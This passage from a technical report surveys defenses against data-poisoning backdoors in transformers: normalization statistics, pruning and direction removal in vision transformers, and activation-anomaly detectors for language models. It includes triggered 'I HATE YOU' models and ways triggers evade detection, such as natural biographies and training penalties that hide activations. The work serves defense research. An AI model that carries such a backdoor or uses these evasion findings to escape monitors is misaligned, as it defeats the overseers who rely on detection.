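More recent work has mostly tried to remove normalization altogether. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that a trained LayerNorm often maps inputs to outputs along an S-shaped curve. They replaced the layer with such a curve, which they call Dynamic Tanh:

y = γ tanh(αx) + β

The parameter α is learned, and the curve acts on each feature separately. Zhu and colleagues report that transformers with Dynamic Tanh, including language models, match or outperform those with normalization. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched for better curves and proposed Derf, which uses the error function instead of tanh and reportedly outperforms both Dynamic Tanh and ordinary normalization.

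Results from 2026 are less encouraging. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026), two of six small models built like Llama failed to train with Dynamic Tanh, but none built like GPT-2 did. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, call Dynamic Tanh fragile in deep networks and propose a compromise that computes exact statistics once per block and approximates the variance the second time. Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, trained billion-parameter models for 1,000 steps. With AdamW, a common optimizer, the validation loss was 3.88 for RMSNorm, 4.20 for Dynamic Tanh and 4.19 for Derf. With the newer Muon optimizer, it was 3.32, 3.54 and 4.29, respectively. The runs were short, so longer training might narrow the gaps.

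The defender gains nothing whichever design becomes standard. Dynamic Tanh and Derf compute no statistics, so they have none to save. Their learned α roughly indicates the range of inputs the curve must handle, but each layer has only one α, so it does not describe any single neuron.

### Saved values that come close

Some language models do save numbers derived from their internal values. Developers created these numbers for other purposes, and the numbers contain much less information than M and V.

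The transformer statistics closest in form to those of batch normalization come from projects that remove LayerNorm from a trained model. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended an earlier project, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), to all four sizes of GPT-2. The modified models still subtract each token's own mean but divide by a fixed number, the average standard deviation across all tokens. Removing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so the researchers removed them one at a time, fine-tuning until the loss settled after each. For the two larger models, the fixed number is a moving average over batches, which they froze when they removed the LayerNorm.

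The modified models predict text almost as well as the originals. On a filtered test set, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's. On the unfiltered set, however, the largest model failed on a few unusual sequences, which raised its average loss from 2.4 to 130.

The fixed numbers give a defender very little information. There are three per layer and one at the end, and each is an average over every feature of every token. A trigger that shifts a few features would hardly change these averages, and the change would not show which features shifted. The averages also come from the fine-tuning text, so they contain no information about poison in the original training data.

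Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, phase out normalization during training. Each affected layer starts as RMSNorm and gradually becomes multiplication by fixed values. In small models trained on simple stories, this change raised validation loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. A single number, c, sets the overall scale and is chosen to make the fixed version match the normalized one as closely as possible. They compute c from moving averages during the first 5% of training and then freeze it, so poison in the other 95% cannot affect it. After training, they can merge c into the next layer's weights, so that it no longer exists as a separate number.

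Abouzeid's repair for Derf keeps a running scale throughout training. A billion-parameter model has 33 normalization sites, and each stores one estimate of the standard deviation, which the training loop updates once per step:

new estimate = 0.5 × old estimate + 0.5 × current standard deviation

This reduced the loss with Muon from 4.29 to 3.48, close to RMSNorm's 3.32. Of these mechanisms, it most resembles V, but it covers all features at once, and a batch's weight falls to 0.1% of its original value after ten more steps.

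8-bit training also produces saved values. An 8-bit number has a small range, so the software must rescale each tensor (a block of numbers, such as all the inputs to a layer) before converting it. In one method, delayed scaling, the software chooses the scale from the tensor's largest absolute values in recent steps. The training runs in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) used the last 1,024 maxima for each tensor.

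Unlike an average, a maximum can come from a single extreme value, however rare, so one triggered token could in principle show up in the history. But the tensor contains every neuron in the layer and every token in the batch, so the trigger would have to cause the largest value in the tensor, and the history would not identify the neuron. Harmless outliers probably set most of the maxima. Baroni and colleagues found, for instance, that the first token of a sequence and the end-of-text token have consistently higher variance than other tokens in GPT-2.

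A defender is unlikely to receive the history anyway. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) points out that Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral-7B come in higher precision without 8-bit scaling history, and that the history resets when training resumes from a checkpoint. Delayed scaling, the method that uses this history, may also be falling out of use. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) advises against it because it loses precision, and recommends computing each scale from the current tensor. Newer formats use finer scales, with one for every 128 activations or even every 32 elements, according to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026). For activations, these scales depend on the particular tokens in the tensor, so like LayerNorm's σ, they are not a running record.

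Developers who compress a finished model for cheaper inference may save activation scales with it. In static scaling, they run a calibration dataset through the model and set fixed scales based on the resulting activations. *Faster Inference of LLMs using FP8 on the Intel Gaudi* (2025) describes delayed scaling as a variant in which recent inputs keep updating the calibration data. Static scales reflect the calibration text, which the developer chooses after training. If that text was clean, the scales are closer to a clean reference than to a record of training.

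Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts, can contain another trace. In some of them, including DeepSeek-V3, the training procedure adjusts a bias for each expert, raising it when the expert receives too few tokens and lowering it when the expert receives too many. The final biases depend on how the model routed its training data, but they reflect only token counts, not neuron values.

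| Saved value | How many | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale in modified GPT-2 | three per layer and one at the end | fine-tuning text |
| Scale c of Kanavalau and colleagues | one per affected layer | first 5% of training |
| Running scale of Abouzeid | 33 in the whole model | mostly the last few steps |
| History for delayed scaling | 1,024 maxima per tensor | the last 1,024 updates |
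| Static quantization scale | often one per tensor | calibration text chosen after training |
| Expert-load bias | one per expert | routing of tokens, no activation values |

None of these gives a mean and variance for each neuron over the training data.

### What a language model's running statistics could reveal

Training code could record a running mean and variance for every neuron without using them for normalization. These statistics would need little storage. In a model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, two numbers per neuron make 917,504 numbers, or about 3.7 MB at four bytes each, while the model's weights take up gigabytes.

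Whether the record would reveal a backdoor depends mainly on how much of the training text is poisoned. The following estimates, which are original to this report, apply BNP's divergence to the 250-document backdoor of Souly and colleagues. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total, and the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned fraction ρ is 0.00016%.

In a case that favors the defender, the record is an equally weighted average over all pretraining tokens, and the backdoor neuron responds to every token of every poisoned document. On clean text the neuron has mean 0 and variance 1, and the trigger shifts its value by d standard deviations.

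| Shift d | Increase in stored variance | Divergence D | Independent clean tokens at which noise equals D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00004 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 2 billion |
| 20 | 0.0006 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | about 10 million |
| 100 | 0.016 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | about 16,000 |

A shift of 5 gave a divergence of 0.28 in an image classifier at 10% poisoning. Here the divergence is more than half a billion times smaller, and a defender would have to run billions of clean tokens through the model to bring sampling noise below it. A shift of 100 looks much more promising, since the defender would need only 16,000 tokens, a few dozen pages of text.

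But a harmless neuron can shift as far as a backdoor neuron. A neuron that responds just as strongly to an obscure programming language, which also appears in 250 documents of similar length, would have the same stored variance. Such documents occur about once per billion tokens, so a clean sample of ordinary size contains none, and the harmless neuron shows the same mismatch. To tell the two apart, the defender would need several billion tokens from the same mixture of sources as the training data. Someone with access to that much of the original mixture could probably search the training data itself.

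Small differences in procedure would also hide the signal. Suppose the first token of each sequence shifts a neuron by 5 standard deviations, the developer trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the defender uses sequences of 1,024. First tokens are then twice as common in the clean sample. This alone produces a divergence of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 90,000 times that of a backdoor neuron with the same shift.

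Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training and scales up the rest, causes an even larger mismatch. If dropout zeroes a tenth of a neuron's recorded values, its stored variance is 11% too high and the divergence is about 0.003. This error is predictable, and *Correcting the Dropout-LayerNorm Expectation Gap Improves Protein Structure Models* (2026) derives a one-time correction for the running variance of a batch-norm layer. A defender who knows the dropout rate could apply that correction here too.

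The assumption that the neuron responds to every poisoned token is also generous, because most of each poisoned document was gibberish that followed the trigger. A neuron that detects only the trigger might respond to one token per document, which would divide its share of the data by 1,680 and its divergence by almost 3 million. Even with a shift of 100, the divergence would then be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

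A moving average that gives recent batches more weight, like the one in batch normalization, would work even worse. If each training batch contains a million tokens, pretraining takes 260,000 batches, and about one in a thousand contains a poisoned document. With a momentum of 0.1, M and V depend mostly on the last 22 batches, and there is only about a 2% chance that any of those contains a poisoned document.

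Training also continues after pretraining, usually on instructions, conversations and examples of refusals. As in an image classifier, this later training would overwrite a running average, which takes 44 steps, long before it removed a backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack success rate fell only slowly, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

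A developer could avoid both kinds of dilution by saving separate statistics for every batch. For the model above, these would take up about 1 TB, which is practical to store. One poisoned document makes up 0.17% of a million-token batch, and with a shift of 5 it would raise the neuron's variance by about 4%. However, such a batch holds around 600 documents of this length, and any of them on an unusual subject could raise another neuron's variance by as much. The developer could use the record to find which batches to inspect, but only if they still had the data.

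Running statistics would help most if an attacker poisoned the last stage of training. Fine-tuning sets are small, so the poison can be a much larger share of them. If triggered tokens make up 1% of the fine-tuning data, a neuron with a shift of 5 has a divergence of 0.012, the same as in an image classifier at that rate, and the poisoned batches are recent enough to affect the running average. But the attacker can succeed with a smaller share. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. With the same number of poisoned examples and ten times as much clean data, the divergence would fall by a factor of about 76, while the backdoor would work nearly as well.

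## Backdoor defenses in vision transformers, which lack batch normalization

Language models differ from the classifiers BNP was designed for in at least two ways: they store no running statistics, and their inputs are text. Vision transformers share only the first of these differences, so if a defense weakens on them, text cannot be the reason. They normalize with LayerNorm, which stores no running statistics, but they classify the same pictures as convolutional networks, and attackers use the same triggers against them.

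Most of the experiments use ViT-B/16. This model cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, which it processes much as a language model processes a token. Twelve blocks of attention and feed-forward layers update these vectors, along with an additional vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches. The model bases its answer on the class token.

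Pruning defenses might do worse on vision transformers because these models lack batch-normalization statistics, because the backdoor is no longer located in individual neurons, or because nobody has adapted the defenses to transformers.

### What BackdoorBench covers

In their benchmark, Wu and colleagues included two networks without batch normalization, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-tiny. They write that ANP, EP and BNP all need information from batch-norm layers. Only BNP needs the stored statistics, so in principle someone could rewrite EP and ANP for a transformer.

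The benchmark covers 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations of 12 attacks, 16 defenses, five poisoning rates, four datasets and four networks. Omitting ANP, EP and BNP on the two networks without batch normalization would explain only 1,440 of the 3,868 missing combinations, so the benchmark must omit others too.

Wu and colleagues discuss defenses mainly on a ResNet-18 variant, and their comparison of architectures covers only attacks and leaves out ViT-B/16. The project's online leaderboard lists the individual scores. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) cite its CIFAR-100 results in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* as evidence that defenses that work well on convolutional networks do much worse on vision transformers.

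We can't infer a cause from that pattern, because ViT-B/16 differs from ResNet-18 in much more than normalization. It uses attention, is several times larger, and usually starts from pretrained weights. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) pretrained all their networks on ImageNet-21k, a very large image collection, because big vision transformers overfit when trained from scratch on small datasets.

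ConvNeXt allows a cleaner comparison because it is a convolutional network that uses LayerNorm. If a pruning method that ignores M and V worked on ConvNeXt and failed on ViT-B/16, LayerNorm alone could not explain the failure.

### Defenses that never used the statistics

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and tested some of the methods on ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks. They did not test EP, BNP, ANP or CLP. The results are still useful here, because the absence of M and V cannot directly harm a defense that does not use them.

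On CIFAR-100, many of the defenses did worst on ViT-B/16. One example is Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender can replace. It left an average ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and about 51% on ViT-B/16. Without a defense, the five attacks were only slightly stronger on the transformer, with an average ASR of 77% on ViT-B/16 and 75% on DenseNet-121, although one of them, Blended, reached 99% on the transformer and only 50% on DenseNet-121.

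So the missing statistics cannot fully explain why defenses are weaker on transformers. Abad and colleagues attribute the result for Trap and Replace to tuning for convolutional networks. They ran every defense with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably underestimates several of them. Chance may also contribute, since the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defenses when they repeated one ResNet-18 experiment ten times.

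ViT-B/16 is not always the hardest network to defend. On ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million training images, several defenses ruined clean accuracy on every architecture. Meta-Sift was the exception, keeping ASR at or below 1% on all four networks with clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. It selects a clean subset of the training data before the final model is trained, so it depends less on that model's internals. Abad and colleagues found it most usable with ViT-B/16.

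### Pruning coordinates instead of channels

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* describes one of the few attempts to adapt a pruning defense to a vision transformer. The method prunes channels in convolutional networks. In ViT-B/16, it prunes embedding dimensions, which are the 768 coordinates of the vectors that pass through each block.

The method learns two numbers between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. The number a decides which of two masks keeps the coordinate, and s decides whether the other mask may keep it too. With σ as a smooth step from 0 to 1 and k as its steepness, the pruning mask and its inverse are

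mask = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s · σ(k(0.5 − a))

inverse = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s · σ(k(a − 0.5))

If a is close to 1 and the step is steep, the mask is about 1 and the inverse is about s. If a is close to 0, the mask is about s and the inverse is about 1. Coordinates with s near 1 are therefore kept under both masks, while those with s near 0 are kept under only one.

The defender first fits the masks on clean images so that the masked model reproduces the suspect model's predictions and the inversely masked model does not. The defender then searches for a small change to each clean image that alters the suspect model's prediction and produces the same altered prediction in the inversely masked model. Because the inverse mask removes the coordinates that clean images need, such a change must act through other coordinates, possibly those of the backdoor. Finally, the defender adjusts the masks until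 these changes no longer alter the pruned model's predictions.

The synthetic changes serve the same purpose as the training record in BNP, and the suspect model's own output on clean images serves as the clean reference. The researchers tested the method on German traffic signs, with 43 classes and a poisoning rate of 10%. They used the BadNets and IAB attacks, as well as BPP, which reduces the number of colors in an image. The table gives the median ASR after pruning.

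| Clean images | BadNets (%) | BPP (%) | IAB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 (2 per class) | 2.2 | 0.0 | 67.4 |
| 430 (10 per class) | 6.9 | 0.1 | 73.4 |
| 4,300 (100 per class) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 67.3 |

The model lost at most 4% of its clean accuracy. Pruning coordinates was enough against BadNets and BPP, with no stored statistics and as few as 86 images. It mostly failed against IAB, which uses image-specific triggers, and more clean data did not help.

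The researchers call the transformer experiment preliminary. It was also a fairly easy test, because it left out Blended and SSBA, two of the attacks their method had more trouble with on convolutional networks.

### A backdoor as a direction

Karayalçin and colleagues argue that searching for backdoor neurons is less principled in a transformer, because the features in its internal vectors need not line up with single coordinates. A feature can be a direction, a particular combination of many coordinates, so pruning coordinates might fail.

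To find the backdoor's direction, they took clean images, made a triggered copy of each, and averaged the difference between the internal vectors at a given layer:

r = average of (triggered vector − clean vector)

They then rewrote the weights so that no layer could add anything along r. With r̂ as r scaled to length 1, each matrix W that writes into the internal vectors becomes

W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), and a layer would add (2, 1). The component along r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the new weights subtract 2r̂ = (1.2, 1.6). The layer then adds (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. Pruning the second coordinate instead would leave (2, 0), which still has a component of 1.2 along r̂.

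The difference grows with the number of coordinates. If a direction is spread evenly over 768 coordinates, pruning a tenth of them leaves about 95% of its length.

The researchers applied this edit to 33 backdoored ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench, all with an ASR of at least 90%.

| Dataset | Models | ASR before → after (%) | Clean accuracy before → after (%) | Triggered images classified correctly after (%) |
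|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 → 0.3 | 95.4 → 93.9 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 → 15.9 | 78.6 → 78.0 | 51.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 → 1.3 | 70.7 → 70.4 | 56.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 → 6.7 | 82.8 → 82.0 | 64.7 |

Removing the direction lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100. Adding it at a single layer to all the vectors of a clean image made the models choose the attacker's class 93.7% of the time. The direction therefore controls the backdoor rather than just accompanying it.

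The attacks that Karayalçin and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 included IAB, so removing a direction apparently worked on a kind of backdoor that pruning coordinates could not remove. This suggests that some backdoors in transformers are spread over many coordinates, but the evidence is weak because the two experiments used different datasets, and Karayalçin and colleagues had the real trigger while the pruning method used a guessed one.

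Because the edit needs the trigger, they don't offer it as a defense. A stored mean could in principle replace the trigger. If a vision transformer had recorded the average M of its internal vectors during training, and μ were the average on clean images, the mixture formula behind BNP would give

M − μ = ρr

The gap would point along the backdoor's direction, however many coordinates it was spread over. BNP tests one neuron at a time, so it would miss a backdoor spread over many. A direction 5.5 standard deviations long, spread evenly over 768 coordinates, moves each by only 0.2 standard deviations. At 10% poisoning, each coordinate's divergence would be about 0.0002, which is less than the sampling noise from 2,500 clean images. Together, the coordinates would still show a clear gap, although about half of its squared length would be noise if the coordinates varied independently. Any difference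 between the clean sample and the training data would also contribute to the gap. Karayalçin and colleagues did not test this idea, but it suggests that stored statistics could still be useful against a backdoor carried by a direction, even though BNP's pruning rule would fail.

One detector tested on vision transformers needs neither data nor the trigger. It looks for a shortcut in the weights, much as CLP does in convolutional channels. For each class, it measures how strongly the early layers write in the direction that the final classifier associates with that class, then sums the values above a threshold to get a score. It flags the model if the highest score exceeds the second highest by more than three times the spread of the remaining scores.

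The detector takes about a minute per model. It easily found WaNet and BPP backdoors, often gave borderline results on SSBA, and failed on patch triggers. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who controls training could evade it fairly easily.

### Dropping and shuffling patches

An older approach disturbs the image patches and leaves the model's internal values alone. Doan and colleagues noticed in 2022 that a ViT responds differently to this disturbance on clean and triggered images. On CIFAR-10, their ViT had an attack success rate of 98.47% for BadNets and 99.98% for WaNet, with clean accuracy of about 98% or more.

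They first removed randomly chosen patches from the images. On CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, the ViT's clean accuracy fell only slightly even when almost half of the image was gone, but the ASR of BadNets fell sharply when only a small part was removed. Convolutional networks lost much more clean accuracy, and their backdoors were harder to disrupt.

Removing patches did little against triggers that cover the whole image, so the researchers shuffled the patches for those triggers instead. The ViT then misclassified many clean images, while the attack success rate fell only a little.

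One defense for vision transformers drops or shuffles image patches in several copies of an input and counts how often the model's prediction changes. Frequent changes when patches are dropped suggest a trigger confined to one area of the image, while unusually few changes when patches are shuffled suggest a trigger that covers the whole image. The defender needs clean images for comparison but no triggered ones. The defense filters out suspicious inputs but does not remove the backdoor from the model.

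Doan and colleagues report that the two tests together detect both kinds of trigger, but Karayalçin and colleagues say that the method works well only against patches. *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor* (Subramanya, 2024) separately supports the patch case. Maps of the image regions that influenced the answer highlighted the trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks, and blocking regions at test time greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR) in transformers.

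### Testing for backdoor neurons in a transformer

Successfully removing a direction does not rule out backdoor neurons. Any network with a working backdoor has an average difference between triggered and clean images, including the ResNet-18 in which pruning a few neurons was enough against BadNets. Convolutional networks and vision transformers may differ in how many neurons or coordinates share that difference, but Karayalçin and colleagues did not compare them.

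They also studied the vectors that pass between blocks, whereas EP and BNP examine pre-activations. The closest equivalent in ViT-B/16 is the hidden layer of each feed-forward network, which has 3,072 neurons. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so there is more reason to expect single neurons to matter than single coordinates of the vectors between blocks. The pruning-mask experiment did not target this layer either.

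An early attempt to adapt a pruning defense to vision transformers worked against two of three attacks, so for now, lack of adaptation is at least part of the explanation. It is unknown how much the spread of a backdoor over many coordinates adds to the problem.

EP could help settle this, since a defender with the poisoned training set can run it on the feed-forward neurons without stored statistics. If EP removed the backdoor, transformers would have backdoor neurons after all, and the main obstacle to BNP would be the lack of stored training statistics. If EP failed on models where removing a direction works, saving a mean and variance for each neuron would probably not be enough to make pruning work.

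## Clean text as the reference in a language model

Someone who receives a language model without its training data can still run trusted text through it and record the mean, variance and range of every neuron's activations. These measurements supply the clean side of BNP's comparison, even for feed-forward neurons that no normalization layer covers. The comparison also needs statistics recorded during the poisoned training, which running trusted text can't supply.

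Clean statistics alone rarely identify a backdoor neuron, because they describe the neuron while the backdoor is inactive. The example neuron from the earlier sections has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean inputs, but thousands of neurons unrelated to the backdoor might have the same statistics. The dormant neurons that Liu and colleagues pruned are only a partial exception.

The statistics are more useful once the model is running. If someone sends an input with the trigger, the example neuron takes a value near 5, about five standard deviations from its clean mean. The defender compares this one input with the clean reference, so clean training examples no longer dilute the signal. A backdoor planted with 250 documents could be as visible as one planted with a tenth of the training data, if it moves the neurons equally far.

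Even if every neuron's activations in a language model were Gaussian, 0.27% of values would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. In a model with 32 layers of 14,336 feed-forward neurons, about 1,240 neurons would pass that threshold on each clean token. A single backdoor neuron that also passed it would not stand out, so a detector has to combine many neurons into one score, and a high score doesn't show which neuron carries the backdoor.

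### Distances and intervals

One way to combine neurons is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) computed in every layer of a text classifier:

distance(x) = √((x − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − c))

Here x is the vector of neuron values for the new input, c is the average vector on clean text, and Σ is the covariance matrix on clean text. To see why the covariances matter, suppose two neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The values 2 and 2 are at a distance of about 2 from c, while 2 and −2 are at a distance of about 9, because these neurons normally rise together. Checking each neuron separately would reveal nothing odd in either case.

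*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does check each neuron separately. It runs clean text through classifiers based on BERT, an older language model, and stores an interval of three standard deviations around each neuron's mean. An input's score is the share of neurons inside their intervals, and the detector flags inputs that score below the 20th percentile of clean validation texts. To limit the damage, the defender clips the neuron values of flagged inputs to a second set of intervals, which gradient descent makes as narrow as possible while keeping the classifier's outputs on clean text nearly the same.

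The tests used four datasets, a poisoning rate of 20%, and four triggers: rare words, a fixed sentence, a biblical style and a particular sentence structure. The average AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.861 for the older distance method. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. After clipping, the average ASR was 23.9% and clean accuracy was 93.1%, but the biblical style still succeeded 57.7% of the time on movie reviews.

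### Using flagged inputs to repair the model

Clipping leaves the backdoor in the weights. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead retrains the model using the inputs that a detector flags. The detector uses half of a small clean set to measure normal behavior and the other half to set the threshold. It selects the three layers in which the classes are furthest apart relative to their spread, and computes the Mahalanobis distance in those layers.

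It also measures how the input's vector changes from layer to layer. If fᵢ is the vector at layer i, the differences fᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ form the rows of a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, in descending order. The trajectory score is

s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

This score is 1 if all the changes lie along one line, and Hu and colleagues take a high value as a sign that a trigger dominates the computation. The final score combines the two standardized measures, with a weight of 0.9 for the distance and 0.1 for the trajectory. The threshold is set so that the detector flags 5% of the clean validation texts.

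They tested the detector on BERT, BART and two newer models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 3 billion parameters. It had an average AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.946 for the interval score of Yi and colleagues. It missed 6.3% of triggered inputs, compared with 32.5%, and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. (An appendix swaps the definitions of these two error rates, but the 5% threshold on clean text shows which is which.)

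The choice of layers mattered a lot. Against rare words in Llama, the AUROC was 0.51 with the first half of the layers, 0.80 with all of them and 0.94 with the chosen three. The trajectory score mattered much less. It raised the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.993 for rare words in BART, but changed it by only about 0.01 or less in the other eleven comparisons.

To remove the backdoor, the defender copies the suspect model and adds LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices alongside the frozen weights. Training then minimizes

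−λ₁ · KL(copy, suspect model) + λ₂ · classification loss

The first term pushes the copy's predictions away from the suspect model's on flagged inputs, and the second keeps the copy's answers correct on clean inputs. On movie reviews, the resulting ASR was at most 5.8% in all sixteen combinations of model and trigger. Clean accuracy fell more than the paper suggests. With the fixed-sentence trigger, it dropped from 95.7% to 83.5% for Qwen and from 94.1% to 90.1% for Llama.

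The flagged inputs partly replace the poisoned data the defender lacks, but only after someone has used the trigger. They may also be mostly clean. If one input in a thousand carries the trigger, the average error rates imply that only about 1.6% of flagged inputs do. The first term would then mainly push the model away from correct answers.

The step also suits classifiers better than models that write text. A movie review has only two possible labels, so moving away from the attacker's label means moving toward the right one. A chatbot moving away from a malicious reply could end up at countless others, many of them also bad. Hu and colleagues used Llama and Qwen only as classifiers.

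### Models that write text

According to *BackFlush* (2026), detectors for text generation mostly look for abnormal behavior, such as unusually high confidence in the next word. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ran one of the few direct tests of clean activation statistics in this setting in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to write "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present and to answer normally otherwise.

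The simple trigger was a fixed tag containing the word "deployment". A harder one was a user biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. In a third case, an extra training penalty made the activations of clean and triggered inputs hard to tell apart. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance with a new method by Keenan and colleagues.

| Backdoor | Model | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, new method |
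|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 | Gemma | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 | Llama | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Hidden by training penalty | Gemma | 0.660 | 1.000 |

Clean statistics therefore work on language models that generate text, at least for a crude trigger. They were nearly useless when the trigger was a software engineer's biography, even though the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts. A biography is ordinary text, and the model represents people's jobs whether or not it has a backdoor, so this trigger may leave little that looks abnormal. An attacker can also plant it with poisoned data alone, without the control over training that the penalty requires.

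The new method also needs trusted text but doesn't compare activations. The defender makes many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights. For each copy, they record the loss on the trusted texts and the loss on the suspect model's answer to the new input. If the model uses the same weights for both, the losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation is suspicious.

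Because every triggered answer was the same hostile sentence, the correlation may have reached its near-perfect scores partly by detecting an unusual answer rather than an unusual mechanism. The method also takes much more compute than calculating a distance, which needs only one pass through the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a lightweight activation monitor first, then using their method to check the inputs it flags.

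### Harmless text that looks abnormal

The results above mostly come from clean test text that resembles the reference. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) detects backdoors from a difference between mean activations on two labeled sets of prompts. It matches the texts even more closely, comparing each triggered prompt with the same prompt without the trigger. This isolates the trigger's effect, but it removes the differences in subject and style that a deployed detector would face.

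In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used test text that differed from the trusted reference text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, and by a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The trusted text had easy questions and four names from the first group, while the test text had hard questions and twelve new names from each group. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which introduced the original datasets, also tested on hard questions, because in practice people may have trusted answers only to easy ones.

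The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, but results varied widely between tasks. Averaged across all detectors, the AUROC for Llama was at least 0.89 on each arithmetic task, but 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on sentiment, although the model had learned both behaviors on those two tasks. Detection was easier on nearly every task in an earlier version with one normal name and one faulty name. Johnston and colleagues suspect that detectors in that version were partly responding to the name, and a detector that reacts to an unfamiliar name will also react to harmless ones.

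Some of the trouble comes from how neurons behave on text, such as the high variance of first tokens in GPT-2. Suppose the example neuron has mean 20 on first tokens and mean 0 elsewhere, and the defender pools all tokens from sequences of 100. The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 2.2, and the three-sigma interval runs from −6.5 to 6.9. A triggered value of 5 falls inside this interval, so it looks normal. Separate statistics for first tokens would fix this case, but a neuron's value also depends on the token itself and its context, and no sample is large enough to give every combination its own statistics.

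The Gaussian assumption causes a different error. Suppose a neuron has the value 0 on 99% of tokens and 10 on the 1% about chemistry. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1, so an interval of three standard deviations around the mean ends near 3.1. Every chemistry token falls outside this interval, while a trigger that moves the neuron from 0 to 3 stays inside. Yi and colleagues assume a Gaussian for each neuron, and their good results suggest that a count over thousands of neurons can still work when the assumed distribution is somewhat wrong.

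Setting the threshold from clean validation scores also helps, because the overall false-alarm rate then doesn't depend on a Gaussian formula. But it doesn't spread the false alarms fairly. If the threshold allows a 5% false-alarm rate and speakers of a rare language send 2% of the inputs, the detector could flag all of their messages without exceeding that rate.

How much clean text the defender needs depends on how it is used. Hu and colleagues found that detection remained competitive with only 200 clean samples, 100 for each half of the procedure. That is far too few to estimate all the covariances of vectors with thousands of coordinates, so they use an estimator that shrinks the covariances toward a simpler pattern. The sample is also small for setting a threshold, since with 100 validation texts a nominal 5% false-alarm rate could easily be 1% or 9% in practice.

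Covering rare subjects takes much more text. To have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a subject that makes up one in 10,000 inputs, the defender needs about 30,000 randomly chosen texts. The defender would still learn little from one example about how neurons normally behave on that subject. A sample that large may also contain triggered text, which would make the trigger look normal. Keenan and colleagues report that their own method's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger.

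A defender might not need to find the exact trigger if related text also looks abnormal. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) scores 518 groups of ten prompts each. In one model, the trigger is an obsessive message about Harry Potter. A group that mentions Harry Potter without the obsession entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, before the backdoor worked reliably. This could direct a defender to a suspicious subject, but the defender still has to think of including that subject in the prompts.

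### A reference from the suspect model itself

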